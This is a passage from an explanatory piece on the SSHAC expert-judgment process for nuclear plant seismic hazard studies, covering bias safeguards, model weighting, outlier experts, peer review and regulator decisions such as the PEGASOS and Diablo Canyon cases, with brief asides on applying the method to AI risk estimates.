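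Anchoring is a particular problem because the result has practical consequences. A sponsor may already have picked a reactor design that its manufacturer has qualified for a certain level of shaking. A higher result would cause problems for the sponsor, so evaluators who know the threshold may drift toward a result below it. They may also anchor on an earlier study of the same site or on a sense that the region is "low hazard".

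NRC's solution is to show evaluators early results only in normalized form. The analyst divides every level of shaking by the level that a base-case model gives at a chosen annual frequency, often 1 in 10,000. Suppose the base case gives 0.30g at that frequency and an alternative source model gives 0.36g. The evaluators see 1.0 and 1.2. They learn that the choice of model changes the shaking by 20%, and so deserves attention, but not whether either result exceeds the design value. The annual frequencies stay visible, so the evaluators can see whether the choice matters more for rarer earthquakes.

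This gives evaluators useful feedback without telling them the answer, but one who remembers an earlier study of the site could make a fair guess at the missing scale. The NRC recommends openly discussing anchors such as these remembered results.

Most of these safeguards address honest error. NRC treats deliberate attempts to influence the result as a separate problem, called motivational bias, and offers weaker protection against it. A conflict of interest does not necessarily disqualify a participant, but NRC recommends documenting it and says no single organization should dominate a TI team. AI developers would have to rely heavily on these weaker protections because many of the people who know their systems best work for companies with a stake in the estimate.

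### What went wrong in the first studies

Hanks and colleagues based their review on three workshops, each attended by about 40 scientists and engineers, many of whom had worked on Level 3 or 4 studies. Two of the five authors had sat on SSHAC, and Hanks had sat on the National Research Council panel that criticized SSHAC's work. The review is a good record of what participants found difficult, but weaker evidence that the process improves estimates, since nobody had run the same study with and without the process.

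Many of the complaints were about timing. Bommer said that his panel most wanted earlier and more detailed feedback, because feedback had come only after the panel had spent too much time on secondary issues. Level 4 studies alternated between short bursts of intense work and long gaps, during which newcomers could forget much of what they had learned. Kenneth Campbell, a ground-motion specialist, said instead that deadlines were so tight that the TFI had to make decisions alone.

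Training was poor too. Robert Smith, a seismic source expert, said many team members did not understand how PSHA works or how their inputs affected the results. In PEGASOS, the ground-motion panel learned about some of the source teams' assessments only late in the project, which caused extra work and delay.

The roles blurred in the first Level 3 study, a ground-motion project that EPRI completed in 2004. A TI team of three built the models, but EPRI then held several workshops in which proponents reviewed the team's work. This let the proponents influence the evaluators after the debate between models should have ended. Hanks and colleagues concluded that the project had drifted to an undefined level between 3 and 4. Kevin Coppersmith, who co-wrote the review, thought Level 3 had a related weakness because none of the experts involved owned the result.

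Observers, including regulators and peer reviewers, resented having to keep quiet during workshop discussions. The committee had imposed this rule to protect the experts from pressure. The reviewers found that experts had rarely given way without good reason, and recommended letting observers speak at the end of each day.

Qualified people were also scarce. The reviewers counted only five or six acknowledged leaders in US ground-motion research, and the same names had appeared in one large study after another for 20 years or more. The Swiss had to bring in TFIs from the United States. The committee's sponsors had wanted independent studies to agree, but if the same few people lead the studies, similar results may only reflect that those people haven't changed their views.

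NRC has since addressed many of these complaints. Its 2012 guidelines included the project technical integrator, a role missing from the reviewers' list of participants. The 2018 guidelines call for early calculations to identify what matters most, and for contact between the source and ground-motion teams starting with the first workshop. Every member of a TI team now shares ownership of the final model. At Workshop 3, the review panel questions the teams, a job that EPRI had given to proponents. Observers have time to speak at the end of each day, and newcomers can join the teams to enlarge the pool of experienced people.

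The field is still small. NRC accepts that reviewers and evaluators will probably know one another and may be working together on other projects. It asks them to disclose possible conflicts at the start and to avoid being drawn into each other's roles.

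## Combining rival models into one weighted distribution

After hearing the rival models defended, the evaluators must combine them into one distribution. Its "center" is their best estimate. Its "body" is the shape around that estimate, where most of the weight lies, and its "range" includes the tails, out to the most extreme credible values. For the largest magnitude a fault can produce, a team might choose a center of 7.0, put most of the weight between 6.8 and 7.2, and set the limits at 6.5 and 7.6. The evaluators do this for each uncertain input, including source boundaries, earthquake rates and ground-motion models. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the hazard estimate will have the right center, body and range only if the evaluators also capture the correlations between the inputs.

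The NRC says that there is no quantitative test of whether a SSHAC study has succeeded, and that if there were, the study would be unnecessary. A lot therefore depends on what the evaluators think the distribution should represent, and the official guidance on this has changed since 1997.

### From the community's views to defensible models

Budnitz and colleagues wanted each study to represent the views that "the larger informed technical community" would hold if its members had done the study themselves. They used "informed" to describe an imaginary community whose members had all seen the same data and been through the same discussions as the evaluators. The committee argued on public policy grounds that a decision maker needs the judgment of the whole field and should not depend on one expert or even one panel. Since no study can involve everyone, the committee treated the panel as a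 sample of the field and called the technical integrator an expert "pollster".

Many people who used the guidelines overlooked the special meaning of "informed". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported in 2012 that some had taken the word to mean "expert", and so thought that a study should survey specialists' opinions. It gave two reasons why a SSHAC study is not a poll. First, evaluators reach their conclusions after a structured process with full access to the data, which their colleagues outside the study have not been through. Second, evaluators must give judgments, supported by reasoning from evidence to conclusion, rather than opinions. The committee had contributed to the misreading by using the word "pollster". Cooke and Goossens, who study methods of expert judgment, also cite the committee's report as an example of a "census", a survey of how views are spread across an expert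 community.

By 2018 the stated goal referred to technically defensible interpretations instead of the community's views. Evaluators must still consider all the relevant data, models and methods the community has produced, but a model's popularity no longer determines its weight.

Suppose 90 of 100 specialists use an old ground-motion model, mostly out of habit, and the other ten use a newer one that fits recent recordings better. A poll would give the models weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Evaluators who judge the arguments could give the newer model most of the weight. The committee's imaginary informed community might well do the same, since its members would have studied the recordings too. But to predict that community's weights, an evaluator would have to guess how 100 colleagues would change their minds, which is harder than judging the two models and impossible to check.

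The newer goal also lets evaluators go beyond what anyone has proposed. The NRC warns that published models may cover too narrow a range of outcomes, so a team may have to build new models that a poll could not supply. But the newer goal also makes the result depend more on the evaluators, who can no longer defend a weight by saying that it reflects what the field believes.

### Leaving models out

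NRC tells teams to remove any model they find indefensible after the challenge, rather than keep it at a low weight to include everyone's ideas. It says that token weights undermine the evaluation, whose purpose is to decide which models are defensible. It adds that they make the logic tree larger and the calculation more complex for no benefit, and that they can affect the hazard in unintended ways.

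Including a model that the team does not believe can greatly change the mean, even if the model gets little weight. Suppose that all the defensible models put the frequency of some level of shaking at 0.00001 a year. The team then adds an indefensible model that gives 0.001 a year and assigns it a weight of 0.01. That model contributes 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 to the mean, which roughly doubles it. The plant's engineers would then have to design for a hazard estimate with about half its value coming from a model the team rejects.

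Excluding a model is the strongest judgment the team can make, and the team must give its reasons. A weight of zero means that the model has no chance of being right. Under Bayes' theorem, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the model can return only if someone reopens the study.

NRC is also concerned about the opposite mistake, because overconfidence and anchoring tend to make evaluators' distributions too narrow. A team therefore has to avoid both adding models it doesn't believe to the tree and removing all but the ones it likes. The team must judge when a weak model becomes indefensible, and in the example above that judgment changes the mean by a factor of two.

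### What experts can agree on

The committee's most detailed advice on combining views is for the TFI in a Level 4 study. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of consensus, according to what the experts agree on:

1. They all believe in the same model, or in the same value for some quantity.
2. They all believe in the same probability distribution for the quantity, or would give the same weights to the competing models.
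3. They agree that a combined distribution represents them as a group, although their own views differ.
4. They agree that a combined distribution represents the whole informed community.

The committee thought that experts would rarely agree on the science itself when the uncertainty is large. Apparent agreement may come from negotiation and strong personalities. The committee aimed for agreement on the community's distribution, which it expected to be the easiest kind to reach, and saw agreement on the panel's own distribution as a useful step toward that. An expert committed to one model can still accept that many colleagues have good reasons to prefer another.

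The committee's ground-motion workshops gave this idea some support. After long discussions, the experts still disagreed about which model they would use if limited to one. But when the committee asked them to spread weights over all the models, they gave very similar answers. One participant said it was "astonishing how much everyone now agrees".

A trial of the guidelines, completed in 2002 for two nuclear plant sites in the southeastern United States, had a similar outcome. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the experts began with fairly different maps of source zones and ended with a single map that incorporated all their opinions. The organizers checked whether seemingly different interpretations really differed, and merged those that didn't. The agency says nobody was coerced. Even so, the exercise shows only that structured discussion produces agreement, because nobody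 could compare the shared map with a known right answer.

The TFI's job is to make sure that any agreement is genuine and any disagreement is about substance. To do this, the TFI breaks each dispute into parts. Two experts may differ about the physics, how to read a data set, the value of a parameter, or only how uncertain that value is. The committee also recommends "active listening", in which nobody counts an argument as understood until every listener, including those who reject it, can explain it back to the person who made it.

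### Asking each expert two questions

To infer the community's views from the panel's, the committee proposed eliciting judgments in two stages. In the first, each expert gives their own best estimate of a quantity, such as the median shaking 10 km from a magnitude 6 earthquake, and says how uncertain that estimate is. In the second, each expert estimates what the whole informed community's average answer would be and how much uncertainty the community would express.

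Suppose five experts give their own best estimates as 0.20g, 0.22g, 0.25g, 0.27g and 0.31g, which average 0.25g. All five then say that the community's average would be about 0.30g. The TFI now has a reason to think that the panel leans low, which the first answers alone could not have shown. The second question also makes it easier to hold an unusual view honestly, because an expert can say that an estimate is lower than most colleagues would give and still defend it.

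However, the second set of answers is hard to trust because it describes a hypothetical community. Budnitz and colleagues expected the experts to base these answers largely on what they had learned from one another in the first stage, so five matching answers may reflect a single impression formed in the panel's discussions. The National Research Council had already doubted that experts can assess the views of a whole field. Evaluators no longer have to represent the community, so the second question has lost its main purpose.

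The committee rejected the advice, common among decision analysts, to ask experts only about things that someone could observe, and not about rates or standard deviations. It thought that earthquake scientists were comfortable with both. Livermore's trouble with the constants a and b suggests some caution, because experts can be comfortable with a quantity and still not see what their answers imply.

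### Equal weights, unequal weights and "weighing"

Budnitz and colleagues rank four possible outcomes by preference, and the TFI should choose the first one the facts justify. The best is consensus on the combined distribution. If the panel can't reach it, the TFI weights the experts equally. If equal weights would misrepresent the community, the TFI uses unequal ones. In very rare cases, the TFI draws the combined distribution by judgment, without fixed numerical weights, which the committee calls "weighing" rather than "weighting".

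Equal weights have an obvious appeal. The TFI does not have to decide who the best expert is, a judgment that would be hard to defend before a regulator, or come up with some other set of numbers. But equal weights need a justification too, and the committee sets three conditions for them:

- The experts must be either completely independent of one another or equally dependent. Complete independence is practically impossible in a small field, so the TFI tries to make them equally dependent by showing all of them the same data and models.
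- The experts must be equally credible. The TFI screens candidates for their ability to evaluate other people's models, and can remove a panel member who acts as an advocate or doesn't do the work.
- The panel must be an unbiased sample of the wider community.

Equal dependence among experts justifies weighting them equally, but averaging helps less as their errors become more correlated. Suppose that the errors of n experts each have variance σ² and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. If five experts are independent, their average has a fifth of the variance of a single estimate. If the correlation is 0.8, it has 84% of that variance, about the same as the average of 1.2 independent experts. Showing all the experts the same data may well increase the correlation.

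The third condition conflicts with the committee's own advice on choosing a panel. The committee wants the TFI to pick a group that covers all the credible views, and such a group will usually overrepresent rare ones. If one specialist in 20 holds a certain position and the TFI makes sure that a panel of five includes it, equal weights raise its share from 5% to 20%.

Unequal weights can correct for this, and the experts nearly always use them when weighting models. Many of the ground-motion experts wanted the weights to change with magnitude, distance and the frequency of the shaking, since a model may work well for large nearby earthquakes and badly for small distant ones.

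The committee illustrates "weighing" with two experts who give different probability distributions for the same quantity because one finds a piece of evidence convincing and the other thinks it is irrelevant. The TFI studies their reasons, which an equally weighted average of the two curves would leave out, and concludes that the evidence is probably irrelevant for very low values of the quantity but can't be dismissed for moderate ones. The TFI then draws a new curve that follows this conclusion, shows it to both experts, revises it in response to their objections and reports all three curves with the arguments.

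This uses more of the available information than an average does, but it also gives the TFI's own scientific judgment more influence, which had worried the National Research Council. The committee preferred explicit numbers wherever they were feasible. People can compare numerical evaluations directly, and an expert who has to state numbers is less likely to give an extreme, indefensible answer. A TFI can also use formulas as a check, running the same judgments through several with different assumptions about how dependent the experts are on one another to see how much the answer changes.

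In a Level 3 study, nobody weights the experts, because the TI team shares one logic tree. The committee's conditions still apply indirectly, because a team drawn entirely from one school of thought can agree on a tree that the rest of the field would dispute.

### One high estimate among five

The case that gave the committee the most trouble was an expert far out of line with the rest of the panel. Livermore's ground-motion study had included one, and a small example with invented numbers shows why it mattered. Four experts estimate that a certain level of shaking will be exceeded 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. The fifth estimates 0.001, or once in 1,000 years. With equal weights, the mean is

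(4 × 0.00001 + 0.001)/5 = 0.000208 a year.

If four of five equally weighted experts estimate a risk at 0.00001 and the fifth estimates it at 0.001, the mean is about 0.000208. The fifth expert's estimate contributes 0.0002 of that, or 96%. The mean matches no expert's view, since it is about 21 times the four lower estimates and about one-fifth of the highest.

Budnitz and colleagues suggest a correction for an expert who insists on a single model and so acts as an advocate. It treats a panel of n experts as if it had another n − 1 members, one sharing the position of each non-advocate. The enlarged panel has 2n − 1 members, so the advocate gets a weight of 1/(2n − 1) and each of the other positions, which now has two supporters, gets 2/(2n − 1). For a panel of five, the advocate's weight is 1/9, and the mean falls to (8 × 0.00001 + 0.001)/9 = 0.00012.

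For an outlier, whose position is also poorly supported, the committee suggests asking the expert to name others who agree. If the outlier admits to being the only one of about a hundred specialists who holds that position, a weight of 1/100 represents the community better than 1/5. The mean is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.00002.

| Treatment of the fifth expert | Weight | Mean frequency per year | Share of the mean from the fifth expert |
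|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/5 | 0.000208 | 96% |
| Lone advocate in a doubled panel | 1/9 | 0.00012 | 93% |
| One specialist in a hundred | 1/100 | 0.00002 | 50% |
| Excluded | 0 | 0.00001 | 0% |

The median is 0.00001 in every row, but the mean varies. In the first two rows, the mean is too high for a plant designed to a mean frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so the plant would have to withstand stronger shaking. In the last two rows, the mean falls within that range.

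The weights of 1/9 and 1/100 come from the same idea with different assumptions about the size of the field. If each of the other n − 1 positions has k supporters, the lone expert's weight is 1/(k(n − 1) + 1). Setting k to 2 gives 1/9, and setting it to 25 gives 1/101. The committee gives no particular reason for doubling the panel rather than tripling it. The correction requires a count of how many specialists share the unusual view, and the only way it gets that count is by asking the outlier.

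The correction is also likely to lower the mean more often than it raises it. The committee points out that the TFI need not reduce an expert's weight if doing so would make little difference to the result, which is generally the case for an unusually low estimate. Suppose the fifth expert had said 0.0000001. The equal-weight mean would be 0.000008, only 20% below the others' estimate. TFIs will therefore mostly scrutinize high estimates. This saves effort and prevents the largest distortions, but a sponsor who hopes for a low hazard estimate will rarely object to the imbalance.

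### If the outlier is right

Suppose the fifth expert is right and the true frequency is 0.001 a year. The chance of at least one exceedance over 40 years is then about 4%. A study that gave this expert a weight of 1/100 would have put that chance at 0.08%, and engineers would have designed the plant for too low a hazard. Rival AI developers would face the same problem if one of them put the probability of a catastrophe a hundred times higher than the others did.

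Budnitz and colleagues reply that the TFI should judge whether the expert's position is representative of the community, not whether it is right. They hoped this would also make the discussion less personal, since an expert can admit that few colleagues agree without admitting an error. The expert gets every opportunity to argue before the panel and the peer reviewers that the view is representative. The committee also wants each expert to document their own position, so a later reader can see the high estimate and recalculate the mean with a different weight.

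This is a fair answer if the goal is to describe what a field currently believes, but protecting the plant requires weighting the fifth expert's view by the probability that it is right. The share of colleagues who agree is only indirect evidence of that probability. If the probability is 5%, the mean should be about 0.00006, three times the figure obtained by weighting each view by the number of experts who hold it. The committee's definition of an outlier makes the problem worse because it lets the expert's colleagues decide whether the evidence is solid.

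Earthquake scientists have changed their minds about large questions before. When the utility behind the proposed Satsop nuclear plant in Washington State commissioned a study of the Cascadia subduction zone, about a century of records showed no moderate or large earthquakes along the boundary between the zone's two plates. Some researchers had recently begun to interpret signs of sudden sinking along the coast as evidence of great prehistoric earthquakes. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 14 experts estimated the probability that each part of the zone could produce earthquakes at all for the study, which was published in 1990. Geologists have since dated an earthquake of about magnitude 9 there to January 1700. Experts polled a decade before the study might well have given very little weight to the possibility of such an earthquake.

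Under the current guidelines, a TI team has to judge the outlier's argument directly. If the argument holds up under challenge, it gets a weight that reflects its merits, however few people hold it. Otherwise the team must exclude it. The committee's weight of 1/100 for a view without solid support would count as a token weight, which NRC now forbids. The change helps a lone expert with a good argument, whose weight no longer depends on finding allies, but it hurts one who is correct and can't yet convince the evaluators, whose weight drops from 1/100 to zero.

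### What a branch weight means

This arithmetic treats the weights as probabilities, but practitioners disagree about whether they are. In one view, a weight of 0.3 is the evaluators' probability that a branch is the right one. This makes sense for some questions, such as whether a fault is active, because only one answer is true and the evaluators can say how likely they think each one is. When the weights are probabilities in this sense, the mean and percentiles of the hazard have their usual meanings.

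The other view is that a weight only rates a model against its competitors. This fits ground-motion models better. Every such model is a simplification, so the evaluators don't think any of them is exactly right, and strictly speaking each has zero probability. Budnitz and colleagues use both kinds of language, saying that alternative maps of earthquake sources have "epistemic" probabilities, but also that an evaluator assigns "relative credibilities" to hypotheses, none of which is likely to be the final truth.

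If the weights are only ratings, it is not clear why anyone should multiply them along a path through the tree. An 85th percentile would describe how the evaluators graded the models, and a regulator could not use it to judge how confident to be about the true frequency. The mean hazard would be an average weighted by those grades rather than the expected frequency on which US plant design relies. Someone who holds that the weights are probabilities can reply that the engineers still need a number. If they calculate a mean from the weights and design a plant for it, they are treating the weights as probabilities, whatever the evaluators call them. Anyone who refuses to treat them that way needs another method for deciding what hazard the plant should be designed for.

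Evaluators can reduce the problem by attaching the probabilities to a physical quantity instead of to the models. The median shaking 10 km from a magnitude 6 earthquake has a true value, even if no model predicts it exactly. Budnitz and colleagues say that an evaluator may treat the models' predictions as evidence about that value and draw a smooth distribution over it. The Canadian utility BC Hydro did something similar in a Level 3 study of about 46 sites in and around British Columbia. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the study's evaluators found the existing ground-motion equations for subduction zones inadequate. They developed one new equation and created branches by adding uncertainty around it. The weights in such a tree describe how far the truth may lie from a central estimate, so the evaluators don't have to say which of several imperfect models is true.

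The committee mentions two other approaches. Peter Morris and Robert Winkler had proposed treating the models' outputs as data and combining them with Bayes' theorem, which avoids assigning a probability to any model. As of 1997, no risk assessment had used this method, and Winkler acknowledged that it was hard to apply. In the second approach, weights can reflect how accurately each model forecasts, under certain assumptions. However, the shaking that matters most for nuclear plants is so rare that there is little data to test the forecasts against.

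### Overlapping, linked and missing branches

The difference between ratings and probabilities affects the mean when two branches overlap, and such overlaps are easy to miss. Suppose a tree has two ground-motion models with equal weights, one giving a frequency of 0.0001 a year and the other 0.00001. The mean is 0.000055. The team then adds a slightly modified version of the first model, which also gives 0.0001. All three models seem equally good, so the team rates them equally, and the mean rises by 27% to 0.00007, although nobody has learned anything new. A team that thought of the weights as probabilities would have split the first model's 0.5 between its two versions, leaving the mean unchanged.

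Links between parts of the tree can change the range without affecting the mean. Suppose a site has ten seismic sources, each contributing either 0.00001 or 0.0001 exceedances a year with equal probability. If all ten depend on the same unanswered question, such as how strongly the local rock absorbs shaking, they are all low or all high together, and the total is either 0.0001 or 0.001. If the analyst treats the sources as independent, high and low values mostly cancel out. The band from the 15th to the 85th percentile then shrinks to between 0.00037 and 0.00073, and the chance of a total of 0.001 falls from one in two to one in 1,024. The mean is 0.00055 in both cases.

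The hazard would be uncertain by a factor of ten, but a regulator who saw only the second result would think it was known to within a factor of two. Leaving out a link can also make experts look less certain than they are, as happened when Livermore drew a and b separately. Evaluators therefore have to consider, for each pair of inputs, whether learning one would change their view of the other.

Missing branches are harder to find, because the weights at every node add up to one whether or not the list of models is complete. The probability that belongs to an omitted model goes to the remaining models, which makes the range between percentiles too narrow. The omission can make the calculated hazard too high or too low. EPRI's 2004 ground-motion study went through a Level 3 process, but its values for the scatter in shaking were much larger than those in recent studies of large sets of recordings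 from the western United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that a follow-up study in 2006 adopted significantly lower values, especially at short distances, which tends to reduce the calculated hazard.

Analysts can allow for some errors that all their models share. Budnitz and colleagues describe a correction factor, D, which is the ratio of the true value to the value a model predicts and has its own probability distribution. If the evaluators think that the true ground motion could be 30% above or below what their models predict, they can add a node with branches at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, which widens the range even where the models agree. But they can add the node only for an error they already suspect, and no correction factor for ground motion will account for an active fault that nobody has discovered.

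## Panel review, documentation and the regulator's decision

No quantitative test can show that a SSHAC study's logic tree is right, so a study depends on outside reviewers to vouch for it. The NRC requires a participatory peer review panel at all four levels, and a study is incomplete until the panel sends a closure letter with its verdict. The regulator then makes its own decision and may disagree with the panel.

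### The review panel

A Level 1 or 2 study needs at least two reviewers, and a Level 3 study should ideally have five. Budnitz and colleagues thought a single reviewer might be enough at Level 1. NRC now rules this out, because one person rarely covers all the subjects involved and reviewers benefit from discussing a study together.

The project manager and the panel's chair choose the members, whose combined expertise must cover earthquake sources, ground motion and the hazard calculation. The chair needs long experience of SSHAC projects, but some other members may be new to the process. All members serve as individuals, so anyone who works for an organization must make clear that they do not represent it on the panel and must avoid putting forward its views.

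In a Level 3 study, the panel has work to do at every stage:

| Stage | What the panel does |
|---|---|
| Project plan | Reviews the plan, including the choice of TI team members |
| Workshop 1 | Observes, meets the project's leaders privately each day and sends written comments afterwards |
| Workshop 2 | Reviews the agenda and the list of invited experts, suggests others, then observes and comments as before |
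| Working meetings | Sends one or two members to watch and report back |
| Workshop 3 | Questions the teams about their preliminary models and sends written comments |
| Final models | Reviews the hazard input document and questions the team leaders at a briefing, before the teams write the report |
| Draft report | Sends written comments, each of which the project team must answer in writing |
| Final report | Issues the closure letter |

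The panel sends its comments through the project manager, and the exchange becomes part of the project's record. The chair combines the members' views into one document, leaves out remarks that only reflect scientific curiosity, and follows up on any concern the teams have not addressed satisfactorily.

The chair must also bring the panel to a consensus. The 1997 committee wanted the panel's reports to allow minority views where appropriate. If the closure letter gives only the agreed position, a regulator may not learn that one of the five reviewers had serious doubts.

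The letter describes what the panel did and states whether the project followed the SSHAC process, whether the final models capture the center, body and range of technically defensible interpretations, and whether the documentation is adequate and complete.

### What the panel may judge

The panel reviews both the science and the procedure, but its authority over the science is limited. It must point out any data, model or proponent that the evaluators have missed. It also judges whether they have justified each weight and each decision to include or leave out a model, but not whether its members would have chosen the same weights. NRC tells reviewers to keep asking whether a model's technical basis is adequate, not whether they agree with the model.

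Suppose a TI team gives weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to three values for the largest magnitude a fault can produce, and a reviewer would have preferred 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The reviewer has no grounds for objecting if the team's reasons are sound, but must object if the team has overlooked a published argument for a larger earthquake or can't explain the 0.6.

This limit stops the panel from becoming a second set of evaluators with a veto. It also means the panel can endorse quite different results. If one defensible but unlikely model gives a frequency a hundred times higher than the others, raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.05 roughly triples the mean, and a panel might reasonably find either weight justified.

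The limit is also hard to apply consistently, because the panel has to state in its closure letter whether the models capture the center, body and range. A reviewer who thinks a distribution's upper tail is too thin has to decide whether the team failed to represent the range or only made a judgment the reviewer would have made differently. The guidelines give no rule for telling the two apart.

### Reviewing during the study or at the end

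Scientific peer review traditionally comes at the end of a project. Budnitz and colleagues called this "late-stage" review and described it as a gamble by the sponsor, because reviewers who find a major problem may force the team to redo much of the work. Reviewers who follow the study from the start can ask for a correction while less work has to be redone. They can also see how the evaluators treated the proponents and one another, which is hard to reconstruct from a report.

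The committee strongly recommended participatory review when a technical integrator builds the model, because one team does all the work in-house and has more opportunity to make mistakes. For a panel of experts led by a TFI, it thought a late-stage review of the science could be enough, since the experts would already have challenged one another, but it warned against leaving the review of procedure to the end. NRC has since required continuous review for every SSHAC study.

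The committee acknowledged that reviewers might lose their objectivity as they interact with a project over time, and that a late-stage review at least looks completely independent. A reviewer who did not object to a model at Workshop 2 has to admit an oversight to reject it two years later. Reviewers also get to know the evaluators and may come to see the evaluators' work as partly their own.

NRC addresses this by restricting what reviewers do. They may only observe at the technical sessions of the first two workshops and at the teams' working meetings, and the project manager attends to make sure they keep to that role. They must not be drawn into the technical assessments. The chair reminds them that they are subject to the same cognitive biases as the evaluators.

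These rules prevent reviewers from writing the model, but do less to stop them from growing sympathetic to it. The NRC recommends the briefing on the final models partly because it tends to reduce the number of comments on the draft report. Reviewers may have fewer comments because they understand the models better or because they have already become comfortable with them, and the number of comments doesn't show which. The sponsor appoints the project manager, who also handles the participants' contracts.

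The committee noted that a study can have both kinds of review. A second group that had taken no part in the project could then read the finished report. For a nuclear plant, the regulator partly fills this role.

### What the report must contain

The project report has to let readers follow the evaluators' reasoning years later, when many of the participants may be unavailable. The NRC requires the report to identify all the data, models and methods that the teams considered, including those they did not use. The teams must explain why they included each branch of the logic tree and how they arrived at its weight. They must also explain their reasons for excluding any model that other specialists have proposed.

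The report also explains why the sponsor chose a particular SSHAC level, who filled each role, and where and why the project departed from the guidelines. In a Level 4 study, each expert writes a separate report on their own model, and the TFI explains how the models were combined.

An outside reviewer must be able to reproduce the hazard calculation from the documentation. The hazard input document makes this possible because it leaves the analyst nothing to interpret. The TI team checks the document before the analyst uses it, and a regulator can use it to run an independent calculation. Anyone who puts the same tree into sound software should get the same hazard curves, but another team that studied the same evidence might build a different tree.

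The results must include the mean hazard curve and the 5th, 15th, 50th, 85th and 95th percentile curves, along with an analysis of which uncertainties contribute most to the spread. The sponsor has to decide in advance how rare the shaking covered by the study should be. A full analysis of a plant's risk may need annual frequencies down to 1 in 100 million, much lower than plant design requires. NRC does not allow anyone to extrapolate a finished curve, because models that are adequate for more frequent shaking may not be adequate for the rarest. The report must state limits like these so that engineers do not use the results for purposes the study did not cover.

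### The regulator's options

Sponsors pay for the higher SSHAC levels largely to gain what the NRC calls "regulatory assurance". The agency defines this as confidence that a study has properly considered the technical community's data, models and methods, and has appropriately represented the center, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. Regulatory assurance is qualitative and differs from "reasonable assurance", which has a specific meaning in the agency's rules on whether a licensee complies with regulations.

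The regulator can start to build this confidence before the study is finished. It should have a say in the choice of level, and it can read the project plan and the workshop summaries. Its staff may attend the workshops as observers and raise concerns at the end of each day. NRC strongly recommends attending, because some important aspects of a study are difficult to learn from documents alone. By taking part, the regulator runs some of the same risk as the review panel of growing attached to the project.

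After the panel issues its closure letter, the regulator reviews the final report. NRC lists seven groups of questions that have been useful in past reviews, covering the procedure, the review panel, the data, the uncertainties in the data, the range of models, the weights and how the pieces were assembled into a hazard calculation. Some concern the panel's own work, such as whether the teams dealt with its early concerns and whether any unresolved comment could significantly change the results. Others are about whether independent information supports the models, and how the teams used preliminary results to adjust branches or weights, which could reveal that a team had trimmed a model because it disliked the result.

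The regulator can accept the study without reservation, accept it with clarifications or exceptions, or reject it. NRC says that rejecting a properly conducted study is highly unlikely and would need significant justification, but following the process does not guarantee acceptance. If a regulator takes exception to part of a study, NRC wants the changes to follow its rules for updating studies, so that the new work also goes through a SSHAC process where one is required.

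### A Swiss study that the regulator rejected

Switzerland is a clear example of a regulator changing a result. The PEGASOS Refinement Project updated the PEGASOS study. According to swissnuclear (2024), the nuclear operators' organization that sponsored it, the project ran from 2008 to 2013 and involved 25 key experts. The operators used Level 4, as the regulator required, and hoped for a high degree of regulatory assurance.

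The Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate, ENSI, did the peer review itself, both during the project and at the end. In its final review, ENSI (2015) judged the models of ground motion and of local soil and rock suitable for use, but found the model of earthquake sources "deficient and not acceptable". It therefore also rejected the hazard results. In its reply, swissnuclear (2015) counted 38 review comments, some of them favorable, and attributed the rejection to six, one procedural and five technical.

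ENSI's *PEGASOS*, a later summary of the decision, explains that the project had concentrated on ground motion and site conditions and had not examined the earthquake sources in enough detail. Late in the project, changes to the source model turned out to affect the hazard significantly, but by then the source experts could no longer question or confirm their assessments.

ENSI replaced the source model with one from the Swiss Seismological Service and recalculated the hazard. The combined model gave higher hazard estimates than either the project's model or the Seismological Service's own. This can happen if one study has more active earthquake sources and the other predicts stronger shaking from each earthquake. In May 2016, ENSI ordered the plants' operators to use the higher estimates and to update their safety analyses in stages by September 2020.

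The case is mixed evidence about participatory review. ENSI had followed the project closely from the beginning, and years of involvement did not stop it from rejecting the results. But ENSI was a regulator with legal powers, and a panel of individual scientists working on a sponsor's project may find it harder to reject results. The review also failed to deliver its main benefit, because the problem was found too late for the experts to correct it.

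ENSI's remedy also has a weakness. ENSI called the recalculation a sensitivity analysis (a test of how much the result depends on one input) but then made the outcome binding. The two halves of the combined model came from different projects, so no single group of evaluators had weighed them together. NRC's rules would probably have led to a new study of the earthquake sources, which would have taken longer but included a fresh evaluation and review of the source model.

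### Questions about Diablo Canyon

In the United States, the NRC questioned a Level 3 study of Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast, before accepting it. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), submitted the study in March 2015. PG&E (2015) reported that the review panel, in its closure letter on ground motion, had found that the work met the expectations for Level 3. But the panel had also asked for more justification of how the model treated directivity, the tendency of shaking to be stronger in the direction a fault rupture travels. That question was still open when the NRC received the study.

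The agency's staff sent PG&E four requests for more information between June and November 2015. NRC's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant, Unit Nos. 1 and 2* (2016) concluded in December 2016 that the hazard estimate was suitable for use in further safety assessments, but did not settle whether the plant was safe enough. The new estimate exceeded the plant's original design earthquake at some vibration frequencies, so PG&E also had to evaluate the risk earthquakes posed to the plant.

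In a March 2024 petition, three campaign groups argued that the study neglected thrust faults (where one block of rock is pushed up over another) beneath and near the plant. NRC records their claim that earthquakes would damage a reactor core about 0.0014 times a year, or once in 715 years. PG&E's 2018 estimate was 0.00003 times a year, about 47 times lower. The agency's petition review board relied on the 2016 review and, as NRC reports, disagreed that the study had failed to account for thrust faulting adequately. An accepted study can thus protect a licensee years later, which is part of what sponsors pay for, but a mistake in the original review could also carry over into later decisions.

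### When to update a study

A SSHAC study reflects what was known when the evaluators finished it. New earthquakes, newly discovered faults or better models can make it obsolete. The US Department of Energy requires its nuclear facilities to reassess their natural hazard studies at least every ten years. NRC staff look for new information continuously. Under the NRC's template for the resulting site reports, staff recalculate the hazard with a newer ground-motion model, choose their own weights for the local soil and rock, and compare their result with the licensee's.

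To decide whether an existing Level 3 or 4 study needs updating, NRC recommends starting with a new Level 1 study that takes account of whatever has appeared since. The analysts then compare the two studies on six points:

- the data, models and methods available
- the inputs to the hazard calculation
- the mean hazard
- the technical reasons behind the inputs, which may have changed even if the hazard has not
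- the new mean hazard against the plant's design
- the resulting risk against safety targets

The comparison leads to one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies | Process required |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The old study still represents the center, body and range | None beyond the comparison |
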